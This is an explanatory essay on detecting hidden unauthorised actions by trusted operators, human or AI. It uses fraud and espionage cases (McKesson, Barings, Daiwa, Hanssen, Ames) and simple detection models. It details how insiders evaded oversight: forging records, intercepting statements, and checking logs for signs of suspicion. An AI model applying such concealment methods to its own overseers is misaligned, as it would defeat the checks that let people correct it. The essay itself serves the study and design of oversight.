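# Detecting concealed unauthorised actions by trusted insiders and AI agents

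## What makes a trusted operator's hidden action hard to find

Every organisation has to let some people move its money, read its secrets or run its machines, and many now let AI systems do part of this work. An operator with such access, human or AI, can use it for something nobody approved. Such an action is hard to detect because the operator often writes, or can at least alter, the records a checker would look at. Auditors, bank supervisors and counter-intelligence officers have all dealt with this problem, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from accounting, where the problem is easiest to see.

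In an invented example, a clerk at a small building firm pays the suppliers and also keeps the ledger of what the firm has paid and to whom. In March she sends £900 to her own bank account, enters it in the ledger as scaffolding hire, and types a matching invoice. At the end of the month the owner asks whether everything is in order, and she shows him the ledger and the invoices, which agree to the penny.

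The clerk is a trusted insider, someone whose job gives them legitimate access to systems, money or secrets that they could misuse. Her transfer is an unauthorised action, meaning one she was able to take but had no permission for. The bank had no reason to stop it because the right person had entered the right password. The false entry and the typed invoice are concealment, which is anything an operator does to keep an unauthorised action out of the records or out of a reviewer's sight.

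Everything the owner saw that afternoon was self-report, an account of conduct from the party whose conduct is in question. The ledger and the invoices look like two sources, but one person produced both, so their agreement shows only that she kept them consistent. The bank's own copy of the statement shows £900 going to her account. It is an independent record, meaning evidence of an action that somebody makes and keeps where the operator cannot change it. The PCAOB, the board that regulates company auditors in the United States, ranks evidence similarly. Under its standard *AS 2310* (2023), evidence from a knowledgeable outside source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone.

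Forged paperwork like the clerk's is common. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers, drawn from a survey of members of ACFE, a professional association of fraud examiners. The offender created false physical documents in 39% of the cases and altered real ones in 33%. Only 11% involved no concealment.

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. Its run can leave a transcript of messages, tool calls and results. The transcript sometimes includes the model's chain of thought, which is its reasoning before it acts or answers. The machines and services the agent uses may also keep their own logs.

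### Three conditions for detection

For the owner to discover the £900 payment, there must be a record of it that the clerk does not control, somebody must compare that record with the clerk's account of events, and somebody with authority must act on the difference. If any of these conditions fails, the payment stays hidden.

A trusted operator's hidden action is hard to find when every record the owner can check comes from or through the operator. If a bookkeeper takes cash from a tin in the site office that nobody else counts, the owner can go through her paperwork line by line every month and still have nothing independent to compare it with. A similar problem arises if the bank posts its statement to the office and she opens the envelope. The bank still holds an independent record, but the owner sees only the copy she passes on.

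A bank statement can't alert the owner to a false ledger entry if he never reads it. Comparing only the totals also fails if the bookkeeper entered the right amount against the wrong payee, because the ledger and the statement will both show £41,300 going out in March. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, states that checks on detailed items are generally more precise than checks on aggregates, and that routine checks are more precise than occasional ones.

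The last condition is easy to overlook because the evidence exists by that stage and somebody has seen it. Suppose the office junior notices that the scaffolding money went to a personal account and asks the clerk about it. The clerk replies that she had paid the scaffolder herself and was claiming the money back. The junior has no standing to ring the scaffolder, so he or she drops a query prompted by an independent record on the strength of a second self-report. GAO says that the effectiveness of detective controls, which are meant to discover a problem after it has happened, depends on how promptly somebody corrects what they find.

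### The basic controls

Six controls recur wherever people have tried to bring these conditions about.

Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody both carries out a transaction and records or checks it. GAO asks managers to consider separating approval, custody of assets and accounting, but acknowledges that this cannot rule out collusion between employees.

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same events, kept by different parties, and explaining every difference. To reconcile his accounts, the owner would compare the ledger with the bank's statement payment by payment, and investigate any payment that did not match until he could explain it without relying on the clerk's word.

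Confirmation means asking an outside party directly whether a balance, trade or event in the records is real. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor picks the items, sends the requests and receives the replies, so nobody at the company can intercept or alter them.

A required absence rule makes someone in a sensitive post stay away for a set period while another person does the work. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) sets a minimum of two consecutive weeks for bank staff, on the reasoning that most frauds need the wrongdoer's continual presence. The Federal Reserve also tells banks to cut off the absent person's remote access and to stop colleagues from carrying out that person's instructions, since either could let the person continue a fraud while away.

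A random audit picks its target by chance, so the operator cannot predict what will be inspected. A clerk who knows an inspection is coming can prepare a perfect file for it, but if auditors might inspect any file at any time, she has to keep every file perfect all year.

A tip is information about wrongdoing that an employee, customer, supplier or other person volunteers. It can come from someone who doesn't work on the accounts, such as a scaffolder who hears that he supposedly did a job in March when he didn't.

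Most of these measures serve the first two conditions by producing records outside the operator's control or making somebody look at them. They largely leave it to the organisation whether anyone with authority then acts, so a firm could adopt all six and still have a junior employee who lets the matter drop.

### How long an action stays hidden

Duration is the time from the first unauthorised action to its discovery, and losses grow with it. In the ACFE survey, the median loss was $40,000 for frauds discovered within six months and $1,115,000 for those that ran for more than five years.

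A simple model gives a feel for the numbers. Let d be the chance that an action comes to light in any given month. The chance that it stays hidden through that month is 1 − d, through two months (1 − d) × (1 − d), and through n months

(1 − d)^n

The median duration is the number of months, n, after which the chance that the action is still hidden falls to one half. If the monthly chance of detection, d, is 5.6%, or about one in eighteen, the chance that it is still hidden after 12 months is 0.944^12, or almost exactly 0.50. The median is therefore about 12 months, the same as ACFE reports.

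The three conditions suggest where d comes from. Suppose, using invented figures, that an outside record covers 80% of the things the clerk might do, somebody compares it with the ledger in one month out of five, and somebody with authority follows up 35% of the differences. Then d is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.056, the same 5.6%. If any of the three figures were zero, d would be zero. If the owner compared the record with the ledger every month and changed nothing else, d would rise to 28% and the median would drop to a little over two months.

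Treating d as constant is a simplification. A scheme that leaves no outside record in March will probably leave none in April either. The 20% of schemes that leave no record would then have no chance of discovery in any month, whereas under the formula with d = 5.6%, all but one in a thousand schemes would be discovered within ten years. Even for schemes that do leave a record, d varies. It jumps in the month of the annual audit, and it may rise as the missing sum grows or fall as the clerk learns which questions the owner asks.

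The formula can be set against the spread of durations among the cases that examiners described to ACFE:

| Time to discovery | Share of ACFE's cases | Formula, d = 5.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less | 33% | 29% |
| 7 to 12 months | 23% | 21% |
| 13 to 24 months | 22% | 25% |
| 25 to 60 months | 17% | 22% |
| More than 60 months | 5% | 3% |

The formula fits the survey fairly well for a single number, but the survey has more quick discoveries and more very slow ones than the formula predicts. Calculated from the rounded shares, d is roughly 6.5% a month over the first half-year and only about 4% a month for frauds that have already lasted three years. This is expected if d varies between cases, because the easy cases are found early and a growing share of those left are hard. Rank seems to explain part of the variation. ACFE reports a median duration of 8 months for ordinary employees,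 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives, which corresponds to a d of about 8%, 5% and 3% a month. People higher up can presumably override more of the checks, and have fewer people above them to act on a discrepancy.

### Why the known cases mislead

All of these durations come from detected frauds, so they exclude schemes that are still running undetected or that ended unnoticed when the clerk retired. The ACFE sample is narrower still, because it covers only large, solved frauds. The association asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and it accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure of having identified the perpetrator.

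The distortion can be large. If 200 schemes start on the same day, half of them clumsy, with a d of 10% a month, and half careful, with a d of 0.5%, then after five years the victims will have found practically all of the clumsy ones and about 26 of the careful ones. A researcher who collects those 126 cases will report a median duration of around nine months and conclude that roughly four schemes in five are clumsy. Both findings are correct for the sample but misleading about the full 200, which were evenly split between clumsy and careful. It took 22 months for half of the 200 to be found, and 74 are still running. Statistics on what exposes fraud have the same limitation. They show which methods work on the cases that people find, and the 74 remaining schemes may be designed to evade exactly those methods.

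To estimate how much misconduct stays hidden, researchers need an event that makes people scrutinise one group much more closely than another, for reasons unrelated to what the group has done. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which in 2001 audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. Its former clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to be suspicious, and journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) searched those companies for further scandals. The study counts only misconduct that began before the extra scrutiny, and compares how often it was exposed at former Andersen clients and at other companies. If ordinary scrutiny exposes one company in a hundred and intense scrutiny exposes three in a hundred, and both groups were equally honest to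 begin with, then ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of cases, since intense scrutiny misses some too.

Their best estimate of the share of misconduct caught in normal times is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. The estimate varies with the definition of misconduct, from 0.29 for securities fraud exposed by auditors to 0.52 for cases that led to a formal accounting enforcement release from the US securities regulator. The 0.33 estimate implies that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

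The weak point in this estimate is the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more prone to misconduct than other companies. If they were, more misconduct would have surfaced among them anyway, and the true detection rate would be higher than a third. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier comparisons that found no such difference, including a matched sample in which Andersen's clients did not correct their published accounts more often than other companies. They also say that they are counting alleged fraud, since the companies settled out of court and no verdict established intent. Because the study covers what large companies told investors, its one-third figure is not a sound basis for estimating how often thefts by employees are detected, let alone espionage or unauthorised actions by AI agents. The share that stays hidden in those cases could be smaller or much larger.

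## From checking the books to checking outside them: 1938 to 1996

Until 1939 an American auditor could approve a company's accounts without looking at its stock or writing to any of its customers, though some auditors did both. The profession changed its rules after December 1938, when a department of the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have recorded trade largely in goods that did not exist.

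### McKesson & Robbins

McKesson's president, who called himself F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica and had a criminal record under that name. His crude drug department supposedly traded in the raw materials for medicines. Time reported in 1939 that about a quarter of the company's $86.6 million of assets existed only on the books. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later counted roughly $10 million of invented inventory and $9 million of invented debts owed by customers.

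Thorough paperwork supported these figures. According to the American Institute of Accountants (1939), the profession's national body, most of the false sales went through an agency called W. W. Smith & Co. The agency guaranteed McKesson against bad debts of up to $900,000, and a parent company supposedly in Liverpool guaranteed the agency. The auditors, Price Waterhouse, testified that they had seen the agency contract, the parent's guarantee and a credit report from the rating firm Dun & Bradstreet indicating that the parent was financially sound.

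Coster and his brothers, who also used false names, controlled the whole chain of parties vouching for the sales in that file, so dividing the work among them gave no protection. An auditor reading the file would have counted them as separate parties. Time's *Price, Water-house Pays* reports that Coster first hired the auditors in 1925 and always made sure the department's sales and stock records were in excellent order. When the news broke, a Price Waterhouse man exclaimed, "Why, that's the best-run department in the business."

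The company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, uncovered the fraud after a decade of audits had missed it. He wondered why such a profitable department never had any cash to hand over, and he took the credit report to Dun & Bradstreet, whose staff told him they had not written it.

The SEC ordered hearings on 29 December 1938. It printed 638 pages of expert testimony the next year, and its *Accounting Series Release No. 019* (1940) summarised its 501-page final report. The commission had to decide whether Price Waterhouse had done a poor audit or whether a normal audit would have missed the fraud too. It found that both were partly true, because the firm had largely followed the procedures that the profession then considered mandatory but had carried them out with too little curiosity.

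The profession had already acted in 1939, when the Institute told its members to attend the counting of stock and to write directly to a company's customers to confirm what they owed, wherever this was practicable and reasonable. This made confirmation a normal part of an American audit. If an auditor had asked to see Coster's drugs, Coster would have needed real stock in a warehouse, which is much harder to produce than an inventory sheet.

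Writing to customers for confirmation works only if the auditor independently establishes who is replying. If McKesson's auditors had written to W. W. Smith & Co. at the address in the company's files, one of Coster's brothers could have answered, and the auditors would have received another self-report. The PCAOB now requires auditors to control the whole exchange of letters, which guards against interception, but an accomplice who receives the letter can still lie.

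### Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 although outsiders had good records of the trading that ruined it. A futures exchange records its members' positions and makes them deposit cash, called margin, against possible losses. Simex, the Singapore exchange, therefore had its own information about the positions of Barings' local subsidiary and collected margin on them.

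Nick Leeson, a former settlement clerk, was the subsidiary's general manager and head trader. He also ran its back office, the department that processes and records trades. He was authorised to arbitrage between the exchanges in Singapore and Osaka, buying a contract on one, selling the same contract on the other, and keeping the small difference in price. His managers considered this almost free of risk because a loss on one position should be cancelled by a gain on the other.

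Leeson opened account 88888 on 3 July 1992. According to *Collapse of Barings*, a reference article by Singapore's National Library Board, its original purpose was to record dealing errors by inexperienced staff. *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of a High Court judgment by the barristers at Maitland Chambers, reports that he used it for unauthorised trades and for positions he had failed to match by the end of the day. He also moved losses from legitimate trades into it, so that his authorised business looked more profitable than it was. He left the account out of his reports to London and made sure its balance read zero on reporting dates.

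The hidden loss at Barings Bank was over £20 million by the end of 1993, over £200 million a year later, and £827 million when the bank collapsed. These figures come from the official British inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), which the Chancellor of the Exchequer summarised in a statement printed in Hansard (1995), the record of parliamentary debates. The scheme lasted almost 32 months, and about three-quarters of the loss arose in the last two months.

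Barings had several chances to find it before then. The first came when Deloitte & Touche audited the subsidiary's 1992 and 1993 accounts. The High Court accepted that the auditors could reasonably assume that an account with a zero balance held no open positions. But it found them negligent for accepting, without investigating, an explanation of why the books gave the wrong date for a payment. The judge concluded that if they had investigated, they would have found account 88888 while the losses were still small.

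In August 1994 Barings' internal auditors examined the Singapore office and correctly objected that Leeson's double role left duties unsegregated. The Los Angeles Times (1995) quoted their warning of "a significant risk that controls could be overridden by the general manager". They recommended taking the back office away from him, but Barings did not do so. Their report was less firm than that quotation suggests. According to The Independent, the auditors also worried that losing Leeson to a competitor would hurt the subsidiary's profits, and they made allowance for its lack of experienced back-office staff. Those profits were partly a product of the hidden account.

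London could also have checked Leeson's requests for money. Arbitrage needs cash because both exchanges require deposits, but the amount follows from the positions, so head office could have calculated how much he should need. Instead, the Chancellor told Parliament, it sent the money without independently checking the requests or trying to reconcile them with known trades. Managers generally believed they were lending to clients. If so, they had lent over £300 million against client collateral of only £31 million, and the bank's credit committee had never formally reviewed the loans. The Los Angeles Times reported that London sent $921 million to Singapore between the start of January and 24 February 1995.

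The inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance ministry found that head office had even better information. The trade press article *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report* reports that details of the margin calls on all the Singapore trades went every day to Baring Securities, the subsidiary's London-based parent.

On 11 January 1995 the head of audit and compliance at the Simex exchange wrote to Barings about a shortfall of margin in account 88888 and asked whether the account really belonged to a customer. The Independent put the shortfall at $100 million in one report and $80 million in another. On 25 January a Barings manager sent a reassuring reply in which he explained the shortfall by adding in the bank's own trading account.

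By then the external auditors had noticed a separate gap of $75 million. Managers heard that Barings had paid the money by mistake while acting as an intermediary between two other firms, a story they could have tested by calling either firm. At a management committee meeting on 13 February, the head of group risk control called the gap an "operational error".

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) helps to explain why experienced bankers accepted all this. Leeson's authorised business involved very large positions, large profits and large demands for cash, so the signs of unauthorised trading looked like signs of success. But the profits should have raised suspicion. At one point managers acknowledged that his supposedly low-risk trading brought in over 60% of the group's worldwide derivatives revenue, and nobody asked how it could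 earn so much with so little risk.

Concern in London eventually led to a visit to Singapore in February. A clerk seconded from London noticed a discrepancy on 23 February, and the bank went into administration three days later. Earlier discovery might have saved it. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that the loss at the end of 1994 was smaller than the group's recorded capital of about £350 million. But The Independent reported evidence that Barings was already technically bankrupt by then, so it is uncertain how much time the bank had.

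The two official inquiries also left it unclear who knew. The British board could not obtain all the Singaporean evidence or establish whether Leeson had acted alone. The South China Morning Post's *Barings management blamed for collapse* reported that the Singapore inspectors blamed "institutional incompetence". But the inspectors also argued that a senior executive had an interest in concealing the losses. They inferred this partly from a motive they described as a matter of conjecture.

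The courts held the people above Leeson responsible for failing to act. In the case against the auditors, the judge attributed half of the damage in the early period to the subsidiary's own fault, rising to 80% by early 1994. From the end of April 1994 he no longer treated the auditors' negligence as an effective cause, because the London office was enabling the fraud by sending money that it should have investigated. Another judge disqualified three directors for four to six years. According to the University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties*, he applied the principle that directors may delegate a task but must still supervise how it is done.

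The Board of Banking Supervision called segregation of duties fundamental and told banks' top management and audit committees to ensure that serious weaknesses found by internal audit were resolved quickly. Separating trading from settlement would have removed Leeson's easiest means of concealment, although later rogue traders at Société Générale and UBS hid their trading without running a settlement department. Prompt follow-up addresses the more general failure, since nearly every warning had reached someone at Barings who could have investigated it.

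### Daiwa

Toshihide Iguchi's losses at the New York branch of Daiwa, a large Japanese bank, lasted four times as long as Leeson's. Iguchi had worked in the department that looked after bonds for the branch and its customers, and he kept control of it when he became a bond trader in 1984. After losing money, he made unauthorised trades to win it back, lost more, and sold the bank's and its customers' bonds to cover the losses. By 1995 he had lost about $1.1 billion.

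Another bank, Bankers Trust, held the bonds for Daiwa and issued statements of what remained. Those statements should have exposed him at once, but they passed through his department, and he replaced them with false ones. Daiwa's internal inspectors compared his books with the false statements and found that they matched. The inspectors could have asked Bankers Trust directly for the balance, as American auditors had learned to do after McKesson. When shareholders later sued the directors, the Osaka District Court criticised Daiwa for leaving the branch to obtain the statements its inspectors relied on.

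Outside examiners also depended on what the branch told them. In 1993 the branch's managers admitted to the Federal Reserve that they had misled its examiners the year before about where the branch traded bonds. They promised to separate trading from custody of the bonds, but Iguchi continued to control both.

In July 1995, after eleven years, he confessed in a letter to Daiwa's president in Japan. No audit, tip or examination had exposed him. Without the letter, the scheme could have continued for as long as he could find bonds to sell. Nobody knows how many similar schemes ended without the trader confessing.

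After the confession, Daiwa's senior managers had both the evidence and the authority to act on it. American rules required a bank to report a suspected crime within 30 days. The managers told Japan's Ministry of Finance on 8 August, but the ministry did not tell its American counterparts. The managers did not tell the Federal Reserve until 18 September, about two months after Iguchi wrote his letter. In the meantime, the branch sent regulators a report that still counted the missing bonds among its assets, and senior managers had Iguchi help hide the losses.

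Until July one employee had been deceiving the bank with false reports, but after that its management was producing them itself. In October the bank also disclosed that a US subsidiary had hidden trading losses of about $97 million in the 1980s, with some managers' knowledge. On 2 November 1995 the Federal Reserve and other American regulators ordered Daiwa to end its US banking operations within about three months. In February 1996 the bank pleaded guilty to 16 felonies and agreed to pay a $340 million fine. In 2000 the Osaka court ordered eleven current and former directors to pay the bank $775 million between them, though they later settled for far less.

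Daiwa had enough capital to absorb Iguchi's losses, so it probably lost its American business more because its managers concealed them than because of the trading itself. The managers delayed reporting the losses because they wanted time to control the effect of the news, and meanwhile the regulators had no independent way of learning that anything was wrong. An organisation that reports on itself decides when to report as well as what to include, so it can conceal a problem when it matters even if it sends a complete report two months later.

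### Why a fortnight's absence exposes a fraud

On 20 December 1996 the Federal Reserve sent American banks its guidance on required absences. It referred to recent trading losses caused by illegal activities but named no bank. It presented the two-week rule as a basic principle of internal control that banks should already have been following.

The rule can expose schemes in which a trader must keep working to hide a loss. Leeson had to deal with unmatched positions at the end of the day and with margin calls, while Iguchi had to find the interest due to customers on bonds he had already sold. If someone else does the job for two weeks, that person receives the margin call or the customer's complaint and has no false explanation ready.

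How often the scheme needs attention therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that it needs attention once every k days, and that an absence of L days begins at random. If L is shorter than k, the chance that the absence covers one of those moments is

L / k

and if L is at least as long as k, the absence is certain to cover one. A two-week absence always catches the upkeep of a scheme that needs daily or weekly work. For one that needs attention every 30 days the chance is 14/30, or 47%, and for one that needs it every 91 days it is only 15%. These are upper limits on detection, because the stand-in still has to recognise the problem.

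An employee who chooses the dates of a holiday can lower the chance of being caught. If the false entries are due only at the end of each month, a holiday from the 5th to the 19th exposes nothing. The Federal Reserve partly deals with this by asking that every absence last long enough for all pending transactions to clear, and by allowing banks to rotate staff between jobs. Having someone else do the work during the absence matters as much as the dates, because if the work waits for the employee's return, the employee will be the first to see anything suspicious.

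The guidance covers people who can carry out transactions or access the books, especially traders and staff handling wire transfers who also reconcile accounts. Managers must document any exemption and tell internal audit who has received it. The Federal Reserve reissued the guidance in October 2025, removing only its references to reputational risk, so the control has lasted for almost thirty years. The guidance gives a plausible reason for the rule but no figures on how many frauds absences have exposed. A theft that needs no further attention after the first day could go undetected however many holidays the thief takes.

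Barings tested the idea by accident in January 1995. Leeson was away when Simex asked about the shortfall in account 88888, and nobody else at the subsidiary could explain it. The Independent reported that the exchange's compliance head called this unacceptable in his letter of 11 January. Leeson's absence had drawn attention to the right account more than six weeks before the collapse, but his colleagues decided to wait for him to explain the shortfall.

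## Spies inside the FBI and the CIA: 1979 to 2007

A spy who copies a document does not have to keep concealing it afterwards, as a trader with a hidden loss does. He returns the original to its folder, no account fails to balance, and the harm happens abroad, months later, to somebody else. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow from November 1979 until his arrest in February 2001, with breaks lasting years. A compulsory two-week holiday would not have exposed his first period of spying, from 1979 to 1981, and the American authorities learned of it only because he told them after his arrest.

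### What the FBI left unchecked

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career in Soviet counter-intelligence, among the people who would have had to catch him. Two inquiries examined how he went undetected for so long. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs produced *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), usually called the Webster report after the commission's chairman, a former head of the FBI. The Office of the Inspector General, the Justice Department's internal watchdog, produced *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003).

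The Webster commission estimated that Hanssen handed over 6,000 pages and 26 diskettes and received about $600,000 in cash and diamonds. He named dozens of people who were secretly working for the United States, and Moscow executed at least three of them. He was often careless. He walked out of FBI buildings with photocopies, and in 1986 he used an FBI telephone line and answering machine to communicate with the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service.

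The inspector general concluded that the FBI's internal security had been based on trust. In 25 years, nobody asked Hanssen to take a polygraph ("lie detector") test or fill in a detailed statement of his finances. The FBI repeated its background check on him once, in 1996, twenty years after hiring him.

Even that check had little chance of finding anything. The investigators mainly interviewed references whom Hanssen had supplied, without seeing his personnel file or credit reports, and nobody required them to analyse the answers. The Webster commission found that nobody followed up on the odd answers they received. A supervisor said that Hanssen was in the "doghouse" over an issue related to a foreign intelligence service, and another reference mentioned his friendship with a Soviet defector. One person thought his wife's wealthy family was helping the couple, while another said that he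 had money troubles.

Hanssen told the commission that the only thing that could have uncovered him was "a complete investigation of my financial positions and deposits to bank accounts". A computer log and a member of his own family could also have led to him, but he was right that his deposits could have exposed him. In the late 1980s he deposited KGB cash in a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. The bank held an independent record of the deposits, but the FBI never compared it with his salary. He explained his spending with stories about family money and good investments. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details FBI’s Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals*, his explanations of how he had paid for an expensive home addition were inconsistent.

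From 1995 the FBI kept records of its investigations in a system called Automated Case Support, which logged each user's searches. To find out whether anyone suspected him, Hanssen searched it for his name in several spellings, his home address and his dead drops, the hidden places where he and the Russians left packages for each other. The FBI reviewed the logs only after an allegation, so for years nobody read his. The inspector general thought an audit would have marked him as someone worth investigating, since he would have struggled to invent an innocent reason for looking up his dead drops.

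Hanssen told the Webster commission that he probably wouldn't have made such searches if the FBI had been monitoring its computers. With monitoring, the FBI might therefore have lacked its best evidence, but Hanssen would also have had no early warning and perhaps much less to sell, because most of what he sold in his last two years came from that system.

In August 1990, Hanssen's brother-in-law, Mark Wauck, who was also an FBI agent, reported his suspicions about Hanssen to a supervisor in Chicago. Among other things, he had heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a dresser drawer. Wauck and the supervisor later remembered the conversation very differently, but the inspector general believed that Wauck had said enough to justify some follow-up. The supervisor let the matter drop, partly because no rule required him to pass it on.

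FBI technicians discovered that Hanssen had put a password-breaking program on his computer while on loan to the State Department. He said he had needed it to connect a colour printer, and his superiors accepted this explanation. Nobody disciplined him or recorded the incident in his personnel or security file, so anyone who later had doubts about him would not have found it there.

### Looking for the spy in the wrong agency

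For much of this period, the FBI had reason to think that somebody was betraying its sources. In 1985 and 1986, the FBI and the CIA lost nearly every important human source against the Soviet Union. An FBI task force tried to establish who in the bureau had known about its two most valuable sources, both KGB officers, but couldn't because document controls were poor and people had shared the information too freely. In September 1987, the task force nevertheless reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. Without a usable record of who had known what, it would have had little evidence even if there had been one.

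A joint FBI and CIA team began work in 1991. Its final report, in March 1993, listed 40 CIA employees with access to the betrayed operations but had no comparable list for the FBI. One of the 40 was Aldrich Ames, whom the FBI arrested in 1994. The FBI then kept looking for another spy, reportedly even more damaging, and decided early on that this one also worked at the CIA.

The FBI squad settled on a CIA officer, a choice the inspector general considers understandable given the information available at the time. A long investigation produced no conclusive evidence against him, but the squad stayed convinced, partly because it believed that an objective process had identified him. Several senior managers had serious doubts, yet the FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that expressed none. The officer was innocent, and the FBI later cleared him. During the whole search, the FBI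 never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees.

Hanssen came across this investigation on the case system in the spring of 1999 and learned the suspect's name within a day. He later inferred from the file that the FBI had closed the case and might look elsewhere. No internal control stopped him. Late in 2000 the FBI received information identifying him as the spy. It gave him a job at headquarters where it could watch him, and arrested him after he left a package at a dead drop. By then, more than 21 years had passed since he first approached the Soviets, and he had actively spied for about nine of them.

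### Why Ames's signals stayed apart

Ames was a CIA counter-intelligence officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in April 1985 and spied for nine years. According to the Webster commission, he revealed more than 100 secret operations and betrayed more than 30 agents. He and Hanssen betrayed some of the same people within months of each other. This probably helped to hide both of them, because investigators had no reason to look for a second spy when one could explain a loss.

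Ames left plainer financial traces than Hanssen, who seemed frugal to his colleagues. CIA investigators eventually found that Ames had received $1.3 million from unexplained sources and had spent large amounts of cash on a car, a house and renovations. Currency transaction records showed three large transactions in his name. Managers had also expressed concern about his trustworthiness, yet the CIA on one occasion gave him wider computer access. When he logged on, he was surprised to find information about double agents that he had no need to see.

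Each signal had another possible explanation. Ames, like Hanssen, invented stories of family wealth and successful investments. Thirty-nine other people on the 1993 list had also had access to the lost operations, and an officer can be unreliable without being a spy. The signals would have been much stronger together, but the CIA was poorly set up to combine them. It created a branch to examine suspicious finances only in 1994, in response to the case, and intelligence agencies rarely used their legal power to demand bank records in spy investigations. The joint team obtained compelling evidence against Ames, but its final report did not single him out from the other 39. The financial analysis finally gave the FBI grounds to investigate him.

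The CIA then made its staff declare their finances every year, and an executive order required other agencies to collect similar declarations. The FBI did not comply with the order for most of its employees. After Ames's arrest, the FBI's counter-intelligence managers asked for random polygraph tests, but the bureau's top leaders refused, largely because they worried about accusing innocent people. Hanssen resumed spying five years after the arrest.

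### Twenty-one recommendations and another spy

The inspector general made 21 recommendations in 2003. Several were meant to make the FBI look for spies among its own staff. They called for a permanent unit whose only task was to determine whether a spy had infiltrated the FBI, a senior outsider from the CIA or a similar agency in the section that runs spy hunts, and a rule that possible suspects take no part in such investigations. Other recommendations called for a central store of adverse information about employees, and for better information to put in it from financial disclosure, computer audits, random polygraphs and more thorough background checks.

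Treverton, Darilek and colleagues (2003), in *Reinforcing Security at the FBI*, an assessment by the research organisation RAND, found a real change of attitude. Field offices that had neglected background checks a year earlier were now calling ahead for the next month's names. The FBI's security managers said they aimed to shorten the time from "defection to detection", the same interval that fraud examiners measure. But Treverton and colleagues saw no plan for a serious red team, a group that tries to break through an organisation's defences to test them. Without one, the bureau had no direct way to learn whether its new measures would catch another Hanssen.

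By the time the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General published *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), the FBI had carried out some of the measures fully and others only in part. Justice Department prosecutors were now fully involved in spy cases, and the FBI had procedures for supervising staff on loan to other agencies. It had added random polygraph tests in August 2003. Between 2001 and 2005, the number of people subject to random or periodic tests rose from 550 to 18,384.

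Much of the unfinished work involved combining warning signs. The FBI had created a unit to find internal spies, then given it two other programmes to run, and disagreed that the unit should have only one job. The central store of adverse information was not fully working. Whether a worrying report reached the spy-hunting unit often depended on managers' discretion and how well they knew one another. Security officers still prepared for background interviews using only a questionnaire the employee had filled in. The FBI had made its old case system more secure but was still using it, having abandoned the planned replacement in January 2005.

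The inspector general also examined the case of a newer spy, Leandro Aragoncillo, an FBI analyst in New Jersey. The FBI gave him a polygraph test in April 2004, before hiring him, and the examiner found no sign of deception. The test could not cover what he later did in the job. On 5 November 2004 a colleague walking past his desk saw that he had searched the case system for the words "Philippines" and "corruption". His group worked on terrorism, he was Filipino, and he had just returned from visiting family in the Philippines. She reported the search that day to the office's security officer, who noted that the Hanssen case had made people more cautious.

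The security officer replied that he doubted there was cause for concern, because Aragoncillo's screen faced the room and nobody would look at improper files so publicly. He never considered asking for the log of Aragoncillo's searches. In March 2005 the same officer helped write a report on Aragoncillo's involvement in an associate's immigration case, but he did not connect it with the earlier warning. Headquarters treated the matter as ordinary misconduct. The head of the office first heard about the November tip in June and recommended an audit of the log. The results arrived in July, and the spy-hunting unit began coordinating an investigation the same day. The FBI arrested Aragoncillo in September. According to the criminal complaint, he had taken 101 sensitive documents, 37 of them classified Secret, and sent them to current and former Philippine officials.

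In 1990 the Chicago supervisor had no rule to follow for handling a tip about Hanssen. In 2004 the FBI had alert staff, a security officer they could report to and a log that could settle the question, but nobody read the log for eight months. The tip had stopped with a man who judged it by how he thought a spy would behave. If the rules had required a log check after every such report, he would not have had to make that judgement. Later government insider threat programmes went further and used software to look for suspicious activity without waiting for a tip.

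### Questioning everybody

The FBI's leaders refused random polygraphs in 1994 because they feared false positives, or alerts about people who have done nothing wrong. The arithmetic offers considerable support for that fear, although the refusal looked like a serious mistake after Hanssen's arrest.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review for the US government, uses the example of a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of whom are spies. The base rate, or the share of people examined who have actually done wrong, is 1 in 1,000. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions. Someone has to set the threshold for failing, which can be strict, so that even fairly weak reactions count, or lenient, so that only strong ones do.

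| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Total who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 | 2 |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 41 | 8 |

The strict test catches eight of the ten spies and wrongly fails 16% of the 9,990 loyal staff, or about 1,600 people, so only about 1 in 200 of those who fail is a spy. With the lenient threshold, about 1 in 20 of those who fail is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass. The lenient test also classifies more than 99.5% of the workforce correctly, but that figure means little when almost everyone is innocent. A test that passed everyone would be right 99.9% of the time.

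In general, let b be the base rate, s the share of spies who fail and f the share of loyal staff who fail. The chance that a person who has failed is a spy is

b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

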